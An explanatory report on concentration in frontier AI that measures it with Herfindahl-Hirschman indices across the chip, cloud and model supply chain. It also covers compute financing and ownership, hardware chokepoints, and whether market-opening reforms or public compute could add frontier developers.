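# Whether market-opening reforms reduce the concentration of frontier AI among a few firms

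## What concentration means here and how it is measured

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only a handful of firms train them. Training them requires computing power (compute), data and skilled people, and a few companies hold much of each. Competition authorities in several countries have published studies of the problem, and proposed remedies range from lower trade barriers to state-funded supercomputers.

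People use "concentration" to describe the market for AI services, the supply of chips, and the small number of firms that can build the best models. A reform that reduces one kind of concentration may have no effect on the others, so whether it works depends on which kind it is meant to reduce.

### From chip machines to applications

A trained model comes near the end of a long supply chain, which starts with the machines that make chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography scanners that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses those scanners to manufacture processors designed by Nvidia and others. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds data right beside it, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one part. Data-centre operators install the finished chips in very large numbers. Cloud companies,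 the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out the capacity. Developers use it to train models and then to answer customers' requests (inference). Other firms build applications using these models, such as writing assistants and customer-service systems.

Economists call the supplier in each of these deals upstream and the buyer downstream. Akimitsu (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that a firm that controls an input nobody else can supply also controls the output that needs it. Foreclosure is the use of that control to shut out rivals further down the chain. A chokepoint is a stage where one or very few firms or states control supply and buyers have no ready substitute. Some companies work at several stages. Google designs chips, rents out cloud capacity, trains models and sells applications, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, partly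 from companies that compete with them.

### Which firms are at the frontier

A frontier developer is a firm that trains models at or close to the frontier. How close a firm's models must be is a judgement, and that judgement affects which firms count.

Five American firms stood out for their compute at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (called xAI in older tables).

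Ranking developers by what their models can do gives a different list. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI also maintains, combines scores from many tests into a single scale. At the start of August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 162.5, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. The next two developers were Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4. Both were ahead of the best models from Google DeepMind (154.6), Meta and xAI, though the error ranges overlap. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so Moonshot's gap of about five points is equivalent to a little over four months. France's Mistral is more clearly outside the leading group. Its April 2026 model scored 142.5, roughly what OpenAI's best model had scored in December 2024.

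A generous list for late 2026 therefore includes about eight firms, the five American ones plus Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A stricter list, limited to firms that had held the top score at some point since March 2023, included only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as of June 2026.

### The reforms, and what success would look like

Three groups of public measures could open these markets. Trade reform lowers barriers such as tariffs on chips and servers or limits on buying cloud services from abroad. Competition policy covers merger control, rules on partnerships between cloud companies and developers, break-ups, and access duties, which require a firm to let rivals or customers use, connect to or move its data, services or patents. Public compute is computing capacity that the state pays for and allocates to researchers or firms.

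A successful market-opening reform might give buyers more suppliers without adding any firms to the frontier. For example, a software company that now chooses among four models could choose among ten. The company would benefit from the wider choice even if the six new models trailed the leaders by a year.

A more demanding result would be that more firms can train a frontier model themselves. To do so, they would need inputs at frontier scale and the money to keep buying them as that scale grows.

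The number of firms at the top may also stay the same while the top place changes hands more often. Economists use "contestability" to mean how easily a new firm can enter and displace the leaders, whatever their current shares. Three firms that constantly overtake one another may serve their customers well, but the market may still be closed to a fourth.

A reform can easily change one of these outcomes without changing another. When a country drops a tariff on foreign cloud services, its businesses immediately have more choice, but the number of frontier developers in the world stays the same.

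### The index, with a worked example

The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40 percent of the market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each add a total of 400. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often the easiest way to read it.

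The concentration ratio, an older and simpler measure, is the combined share of the largest three or four firms. It does not depend on how they divide that share. Three firms with 21 percent each have the same three-firm ratio, 63 percent, as three firms with 60, 2 and 1 percent, but the first group adds about 1,320 points to the HHI and the second adds about 3,600.

Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. A merger is presumed unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, though the companies can rebut that presumption. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, above the threshold, and a market of six scores 1,667, below it.

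For example, Epoch estimated how much compute each of the five American developers used in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, whichever chips provide it.

| Developer | Median estimate (thousands of H100-equivalents) | 90% range (thousands) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4% | 809 |
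| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127 | | 100% | about 2,220 |

A Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,220 is equivalent to a market of roughly 4.5 equal-sized firms, and it is above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The top three firms have 74 percent of the total.

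The same firms have smaller shares when their chips are measured against all the AI chips in the world, roughly 16 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales alone at over 13 million by the end of 2025. With 16 million as the base, OpenAI's share drops to 11 percent and SpaceXAI's to 4, and the five firms together contribute only about 325 points to the index. With 13 million, they would contribute just under 500. On the larger base, the holders of the other 62 percent would add anywhere from almost nothing, if thousands of users split it, to 3,800 points, if one holder had all of it.

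The same five firms therefore look highly concentrated or hardly concentrated at all, depending on where the market boundary is drawn. The narrow boundary guarantees a highly concentrated result, because five firms cannot score below 2,000 even with equal shares. Competition lawyers choose a boundary by asking what a buyer could switch to. A business that wants to run a modest model can use almost any AI chip in any data centre, so the wide boundary is about right for it. A developer planning a frontier training run needs a vast number of chips working together, so it could not switch to a bank's few racks of servers. The wide figure is therefore a fair first look at who can get compute at all. The narrow figure describes how evenly the current frontier developers split their compute, but not how hard it would be to join them.

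The Department of Justice also allows counting the significant competitors when shares are hard to measure or when a wide gap separates those competitors from the rest. This method may be more transparent for frontier AI, because any dispute is openly about which firms to count.

The ranges in the table for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that nobody can be confident which had more compute. Epoch's figure for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosed power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and converts it into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same figure, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it is based mainly on a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI, its rival, sent to investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's,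 but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the parent company owns the chips, and outsiders have to guess how many go to frontier work and how many to other uses, such as recommending advertisements.

The HHI is more robust than the ranking. Moving Google DeepMind from the bottom of its range to the top, with the others at their medians, raises the HHI only from about 2,220 to 2,450.

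A high index also does not prove harm. Akimitsu repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that finding out why it rose requires studying the particular market.

### Concentration along the chain

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, has calculated the HHI for each stage of the chain, with figures as of July 2026. The last column below, added here, gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI.

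| Stage | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

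Concentration rises from modest levels in markets near the customer to extreme levels in the supply of hardware and raw materials. Akimitsu gives no index for AI processors, but he reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of them, which alone would put the index at 7,400 or more. Further upstream, he finds an index of 9,804 for gallium, a metal that chipmakers need. China produces about 99 percent of it, and the index treats China as a single firm, so it measures dependence on a state and is not directly comparable with the company figures.

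He squares only the shares of firms that his sources name and leaves out the small remainder, so each index he calculates this way is a lower bound. For example, the packaging figure is 90 squared.

He also explains why the upstream stages worry people even when their products are cheap. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so even a steep price rise would barely change that cost, but losing the supply altogether would stop production. Akimitsu's policy conclusion applies directly to market-opening reforms: a merger authority can act on clouds and models, but it cannot create a second lithography company or give orders to a refinery in another country.

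His work is a single-author preprint, and its figures for the different stages rest on very different data. The lithography figure is about as reliable as such a figure can be, but the cloud figure uses revenue as a proxy for installed capacity, and the memory and packaging figures come from commercial market trackers.

The model-usage figure is the weakest, though it is the closest to the question of frontier AI. It comes from one day's readings, on 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. People who sign up for such a service probably like to compare models. The readings also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI's own products have around one billion users. The true index for model usage is therefore probably higher than 1,150, perhaps much higher.

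Akimitsu's second figure for the model stage is an index of around 490 for 2025, equivalent to about twenty developers with equal shares, based on a count of who released frontier models that year. But the count defines "frontier" broadly enough to include 164 models, and it gives a minor release the same weight as a record-breaking one. It is good evidence that many organisations can train a respectable large model, but it provides very little evidence of how many can train the best one. The count is therefore not enough to support Akimitsu's conclusion that the model stage is the most contestable part of the chain.

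When he groups models by the developers' nationality, he gets an index of 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023. He marks the 2026 value as provisional, and it covers only 23 models, released up to July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of just over 4,000. The result also depends on which models count as frontier. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Counting only the leading models would put the concentration index at 10,000.

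### How often the lead changes hands

Judging whether the leaders are secure requires a record over time, such as the capabilities index, rather than shares at one moment. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The news site The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's 2026 count of 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with each model staying on top for a median of about seven weeks.

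The leading firm changes less often than the leading model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, eight of the 17 changes were OpenAI replacing its own model with a newer one. The other nine passed the lead from one company to another, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An OpenAI model led on about 80 percent of the days between the end of February 2024 and early June 2026. Meta and SpaceXAI each had access to more than half a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but neither led the list.

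Some of the changes may also not be real. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with a score less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro's, and each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. Even with this uncertainty, the leaders are close together and rivalry among them has been intense, but no newcomer has passed them.

In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Reiko Aoki of the Japan Fair Trade Commission, Japan's competition authority, proposes that regulators look at several such measures together on a dashboard. It covers market power, entry and growth of new firms, innovation, movement in the rankings, ease of switching, and access to key inputs, with weights that vary by technology and over time. This is sensible, but the result depends heavily on the weights. Frontier AI would score very well on innovation and badly on entry at the top, so two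 regulators who weighted these differently could reach different conclusions from the same dashboard.

### Whether less concentration would be a good thing

The economic case for lower concentration starts with prices. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports its AI from a foreign seller. The seller can charge each client firm an access fee to use the AI at all and a usage fee for each unit. The usage fee raises the client's running costs, and the client passes the increase on to its customers.

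The access fee does its damage by keeping firms out. In the model each firm in the AI-using sector must earn enough above its running costs to cover a domestic licence fee F and the access fee φ. Given the mark-ups that the model assumes, each firm then needs sales of σ(F + φ), where σ measures how readily consumers swap one firm's product for another's. Consumers spend a fixed fraction α of national income Y on the sector, so the number of firms it can support is:

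N = αY / [σ(F + φ)]

At a given national income, doubling the combined fee eliminates half the firms and the variety they offered. Capping only one of the two fees achieves little, because the seller recovers the money through the other.

In the model, workers replaced by AI crowd into other jobs and push down wages there. Athey and Scott Morton set out conditions under which they suffer "double harm": their real wages fall when cheap AI arrives, and they lose again when a seller with market power raises the price. In textbook trade theory, by contrast, the higher price would help these workers because employers would turn back to them.

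The model is theoretical and does not estimate how large the effects are. It also assumes that the seller's profits leave the country, which fits a country without an AI industry much better than it fits the United States. Athey and Scott Morton argue, however, that the assumption may be a useful approximation wherever the profits do not circulate widely at home. Because the model compares monopoly with competitive pricing, it does not show whether three sellers are enough or eight are needed.

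The other common reason for wanting frontier AI to be less concentrated is concern about firms' political power. Akimitsu relies on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political influence, which it can then use to protect its market. Giving buyers more choice would not necessarily prevent this if the same few firms still controlled the underlying technology.

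People who worry about AI safety often see advantages in concentration. Suppose a developer needs three more months to fix a fault in a new model. With no close rival, it would lose only some revenue by waiting, but with a rival seven weeks behind, it would lose the lead. Each additional firm near the front makes it more likely that a rival is that close and willing to skip the repair. Agreements to go carefully also get harder to keep as the number of firms grows, because each firm has to trust all the others. Five developers make ten pairs, while ten make 45. Concentration may also help government oversight. Akimitsu cites Girish Sastry and colleagues, who in 2024 listed the extreme concentration of chip supply among the reasons governments can govern AI through compute.

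The safety argument also has gaps. A firm with no rivals can be careless too, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. A developer's temptation to cut corners probably depends more on how close its nearest rival is than on how many rivals it has. With only three firms trading the lead, the median time at the top has already fallen to seven weeks, so a fourth or fifth firm might make less difference than the argument assumes.

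The two sides are also partly talking about different things. Prices for AI services depend mainly on how many suppliers a buyer can choose from, while the fear of a careless race is about how many firms build at the frontier. Someone could accept both arguments and want more suppliers but not more frontier developers. However, a supplier with a year-old model can hold down prices only for work that such a model does well enough.

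## How computing power gathers in a few firms

Frontier developers buy compute in a cycle. They raise money, order chips a year or more ahead, find buildings and electricity for them, train a model, and use its revenue to pay for a bigger round. Large buyers have some advantage at every step, and each successful round makes the next easier to pay for.

OpenAI, the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over time, used data centres with 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 gigawatts a year later and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew even faster because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that it increased about 17-fold in those two years.

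### Raising the money

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The companies best able to pay this are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending of the first four at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Since January, all four have raised their spending plans for the year.

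| Company | 2026 spending plan, as of January | 2026 spending plan, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October plans add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Not all of this goes on AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

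Even these companies can no longer pay for everything out of earnings. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of the four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They borrow to fill the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. According to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026), Moody's sees little threat for now to the investment-grade ratings of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but S&P Global has cut Oracle to one notch above junk.

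A developer with a short financial record can borrow more cheaply if a supplier stands behind it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows one such deal, which pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) for Anthropic:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company set up for this one deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic.
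3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, the chip company that supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

The largest block of protected debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders are also repaid first.

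Google gives similar support to five data-centre projects for Anthropic, and those projects have raised another $15.2 billion. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, because lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

That is good evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about a newcomer. Broadcom and Google took on the risk because they profit when more TPUs are used, and they would want some reason to believe that a firm with no revenue could keep paying for years. Anthropic no longer has that problem. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which cites the company's share prospectus, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand.

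### Ordering chips ahead

A developer has to reserve compute long before it knows how well its next model will sell. Anthropic says that the capacity now earning its revenue is capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports. Its later contracts run much further ahead. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) lists the commitments in a confidential draft of the prospectus:

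| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | Equipment leases, largely non-cancellable |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | To July 2033, payable whatever the usage |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | To April 2036, payable whatever the usage |
| SpaceXAI | up to $84.5 billion | To 2029, largely cancellable at 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | To May 2033, non-cancellable unless Microsoft breaches the contract |
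| AMD | over $20 billion expected | Supply of computing capacity |

Anthropic must pay about 80 percent of the total even if it does not use the capacity. The SpaceXAI deals have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Estimates of the total now reach $807 billion, but that figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

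These promises are risky even for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. A supplier that has to build a factory or a data centre will prefer a customer who can make such a promise and probably keep it.

Advance orders matter most when chips are scarce, as they are now. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Hourly rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A firm that signed a long contract before then may have avoided the increase, while a newcomer has to pay the new price.

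Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that hyperscalers, the largest buyers, also pay Nvidia less per chip than the average customer does. They can also design their own chips, which makes sense only for a company that will use them in very large numbers. Google has gone furthest. Its own chips, called TPUs, made up almost four million of its roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon has a chip called Trainium, which Anthropic rents in large numbers because it is relatively cheap.

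### Finding sites and electricity

AI data centres need land with a large power connection, permits and finished grid work. Such sites are harder to buy than ordinary land, so the companies that already hold them can choose their tenants. Anthropic has five Google-backed projects totalling 1.43 gigawatts, and it spread them over several developers so that the developers could all build at the same time. Few newcomers could sign five leases of that size at once.

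The size of a single site also matters for a frontier training run. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It puts one of the largest, Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, 1.1 gigawatts of electrical power and $35 billion in cost.

Rules on grid connections affect which firms can add computing power. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades that its data centres need, and a small developer would struggle to do the same.

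Even so, firms with money cannot always get computing capacity on time. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside companies were late delivering capacity.

### Training a model and selling it

Besides the final training run, developers use compute for many experiments to find out what to train and how. Epoch AI estimates that these experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A newcomer with only enough chips for one frontier-sized run would therefore lack the compute for the experiments that make such a run worthwhile.

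Revenue from a finished model now exceeds the cost of running it for customers. Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, and serving those customers cost $2.4 billion. In the second quarter, it earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, up from $0.40 in early 2025. It also made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

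The firms quickly put the money back into compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic says it doesn't have enough chips to meet customer demand, so it can expect extra capacity to bring in extra revenue fairly soon.

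Firms with fewer customers have less revenue to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A firm with enough revenue can also rent compute that a rival already has. In the spring of 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. The rent is up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

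### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. It divides chip makers' revenue by estimated average prices to get the number of chips, then converts that number into H100-equivalents. It assigns Nvidia's chips to buyers using Nvidia's statements to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own capital spending. Nvidia has said its five largest cloud customers and hyperscalers account for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. The five have a larger share of all compute than of Nvidia's sales because Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's.

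The estimate has several gaps:

- It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which would push the 71 percent up slightly.
- It leaves out chips smuggled into China, which would push it down.
- It counts chips when the maker books the sale, which may be months before they start work.
- It rates each chip by its peak speed at one kind of arithmetic and ignores differences in memory and software.

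An earlier edition, from April 2026, gave Epoch AI's figure for the five companies' share as about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. The editions differ, so the exact level is uncertain by several points. In both, the share rose modestly over two years and is well over half.

The remaining compute is also unevenly spread. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent. Much of the rest belongs to smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest of these, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, according to Epoch AI.

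### Who uses them

Chip ownership is a poor guide to which firms build frontier models. Amazon and Microsoft own enormous numbers of chips, but their models seem less advanced than Google's or Meta's. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five American frontier developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, scientific software and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

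Whether the five developers have less than half of the world's AI computing power depends on how long new chips take to start work. Assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use, the world total is 16 million H100-equivalents, and the five have 38 percent of it by Epoch AI's September figures. With a delay of two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to 51 percent. CoreWeave said in 2025 that it had cut installation from about three months to a few weeks, which supports the lower share. However, chip makers may book a sale well before a cloud company receives the machines, which would lengthen the delay.

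Others therefore still hold a large share of the world's AI chips, and a new developer could in principle rent some of them. But much of that capacity is already committed under long contracts, and OpenAI and Anthropic want it too.

### What happens if two firms keep growing faster

Epoch AI illustrates the trend with a simple projection. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple what they use every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so after t years it is:

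share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles in about 2.4 years, the solution to (4/3)ᵗ = 2 (Epoch AI rounds this to 2.5). After five years it is above 80 percent.

The starting point is reasonable, since the September figures give the two firms about 18 percent of 16 million. The growth rates are less certain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues the stock will soon grow at about the same rate. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold, which may mean less than a fourfold rise in compute when rental prices are not falling. The result is very sensitive to these differences:

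| Yearly growth of the two firms' compute | Yearly growth of the world's stock | Years for their share to double | Share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 47% |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 | 82% |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 | 35% |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | never | 20% |

The projection looks less plausible when expressed as a share of new chips. In Epoch AI's own scenario, if no old chips go out of use, the two firms would need 30 percent of the chips added in the first year, 53 percent in the third and 95 percent in the fifth. Google and Meta would have to stop buying chips almost entirely, and neither shows any sign of doing so.

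Several things could break the trend well before the fifth year. The two firms could run out of others' compute to take over, and after that they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy. Lenders could also become unwilling to finance the spending. Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in, according to LaC News24. Customer demand might also grow more slowly than expected. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, after more than doubling in the quarter before.

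Any of these would slow the leaders but might not help a newcomer. If credit became scarce, for example, lenders would probably first stop lending to firms with no revenue.

### The chokepoints above the cloud

Spending more money cannot quickly increase the supply of chips, because a few companies control the steps in making them. TSMC, which depends on ASML's scanners, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. TSMC packages the processors and memory together by mounting them side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose dense wiring moves data between them much faster than ordinary packaging could. Every part has to be ready in time. The processor leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipping.

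The main shortage in AI chip production has moved from packaging to memory. Packaging limited production from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from at most 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to at least 65,000 at the end of 2025. By then memory had become the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects it to remain a constraint through 2027. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reports that Samsung's chief executive expects the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027.

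Large buyers get most of the scarce parts. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 percent of the packaging capacity and the memory in 2025. They took only about 12 percent of advanced processor production, because phones and personal computers use those factories too. AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they could gain little memory this way because the four designers already took most of it. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the ASML machines. If SK Hynix accepts, those customers will presumably expect to be served first.

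Nvidia's software is another chokepoint. A model needs low-level code written for a particular brand of chip to run fast, and researchers have spent years writing that code for Nvidia's. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips mentioned in open research papers, finds that Nvidia is still the default. Developers can switch to other chips, but only if they invest in engineering. Anthropic wrote its own software to split its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it says this lowers its costs and its dependence on any one supplier.

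A new developer faces all of these limits however it gets its compute. The Nvidia chips it could rent are made with scarce memory and packaging, and TPUs and Trainium chips rely on the same few suppliers for those parts. If it designed its own chip, it would have to wait for memory behind four companies that already take nearly all of it. Until the memory makers expand, extra money for one more developer would therefore mostly move chips from one user to another.

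### Rival chips and rented data centres

Nvidia faces growing competition. At the end of 2025, it had about two-thirds of the AI compute that chip makers had sold, and Google's TPUs made up about a fifth. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. If world sales kept to the 2.5-fold trend, they totaled very roughly nine million H100-equivalents that quarter, so TPUs again made up about a fifth. Google's chips are keeping pace with a fast-growing market, but these figures do not show them displacing Nvidia's.

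Competition among chip designers also strengthens companies that are already large. Google and Amazon sell or rent out the most successful alternative chips, and their early customers include the leading developers. Broadcom and two investment firms plan to finance over 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028 for frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. More competition should lower prices and give existing developers more bargaining power, but the same few companies could still own most of the chips.

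China offers better evidence that a firm can get close to the frontier with less compute. Moonshot's best model was only about four months behind the leaders in August 2026, although all Chinese companies together owned about 5 percent of the world's compute. That figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad, so they had access to more. They probably still had far less compute than the American developers, so skill or imitation can make up for part of the difference.

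OpenAI and Anthropic are the strongest evidence that a few owners of compute can't keep everyone else out. Both reached the top of the capabilities index with rented chips, and competition between cloud providers gave them a choice of suppliers. To get more computing power, Anthropic has also committed $86 billion to smaller clouds such as Nscale and Lambda, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

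Anthropic went to other suppliers partly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not provide all the capacity it wanted and increasingly saw it as a competitor. Anthropic warns investors that suppliers could reduce or end its access to compute, or raise the price. The large cloud companies are also investors in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep supplying it that they would not have with an unknown firm.

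Bills for rented computing power were also far smaller when these two companies were catching up. Anthropic spent about $2.5 billion on cloud computing in all of 2024, and it now spends nearly four times that in one quarter.

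## How data and skilled people gather in a few firms

Data is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Two developers can train on the same book, for example, but they can't run their training jobs on the same chip at the same time. In principle, data should therefore spread more easily than computing power, but how far it spreads in practice depends on who may copy it and at what price. These terms vary between public text, licensed archives, expert-written tasks and records of users' behaviour.

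### Public text and licensed archives

A developer first trains a model on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. Anyone can start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) puts the public supply at around 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

Latecomers get less training data than the first developers did. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a finding that 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, the program that copies web pages for training. A developer that copied those pages before the block may still have them, but a new developer has to ask permission.

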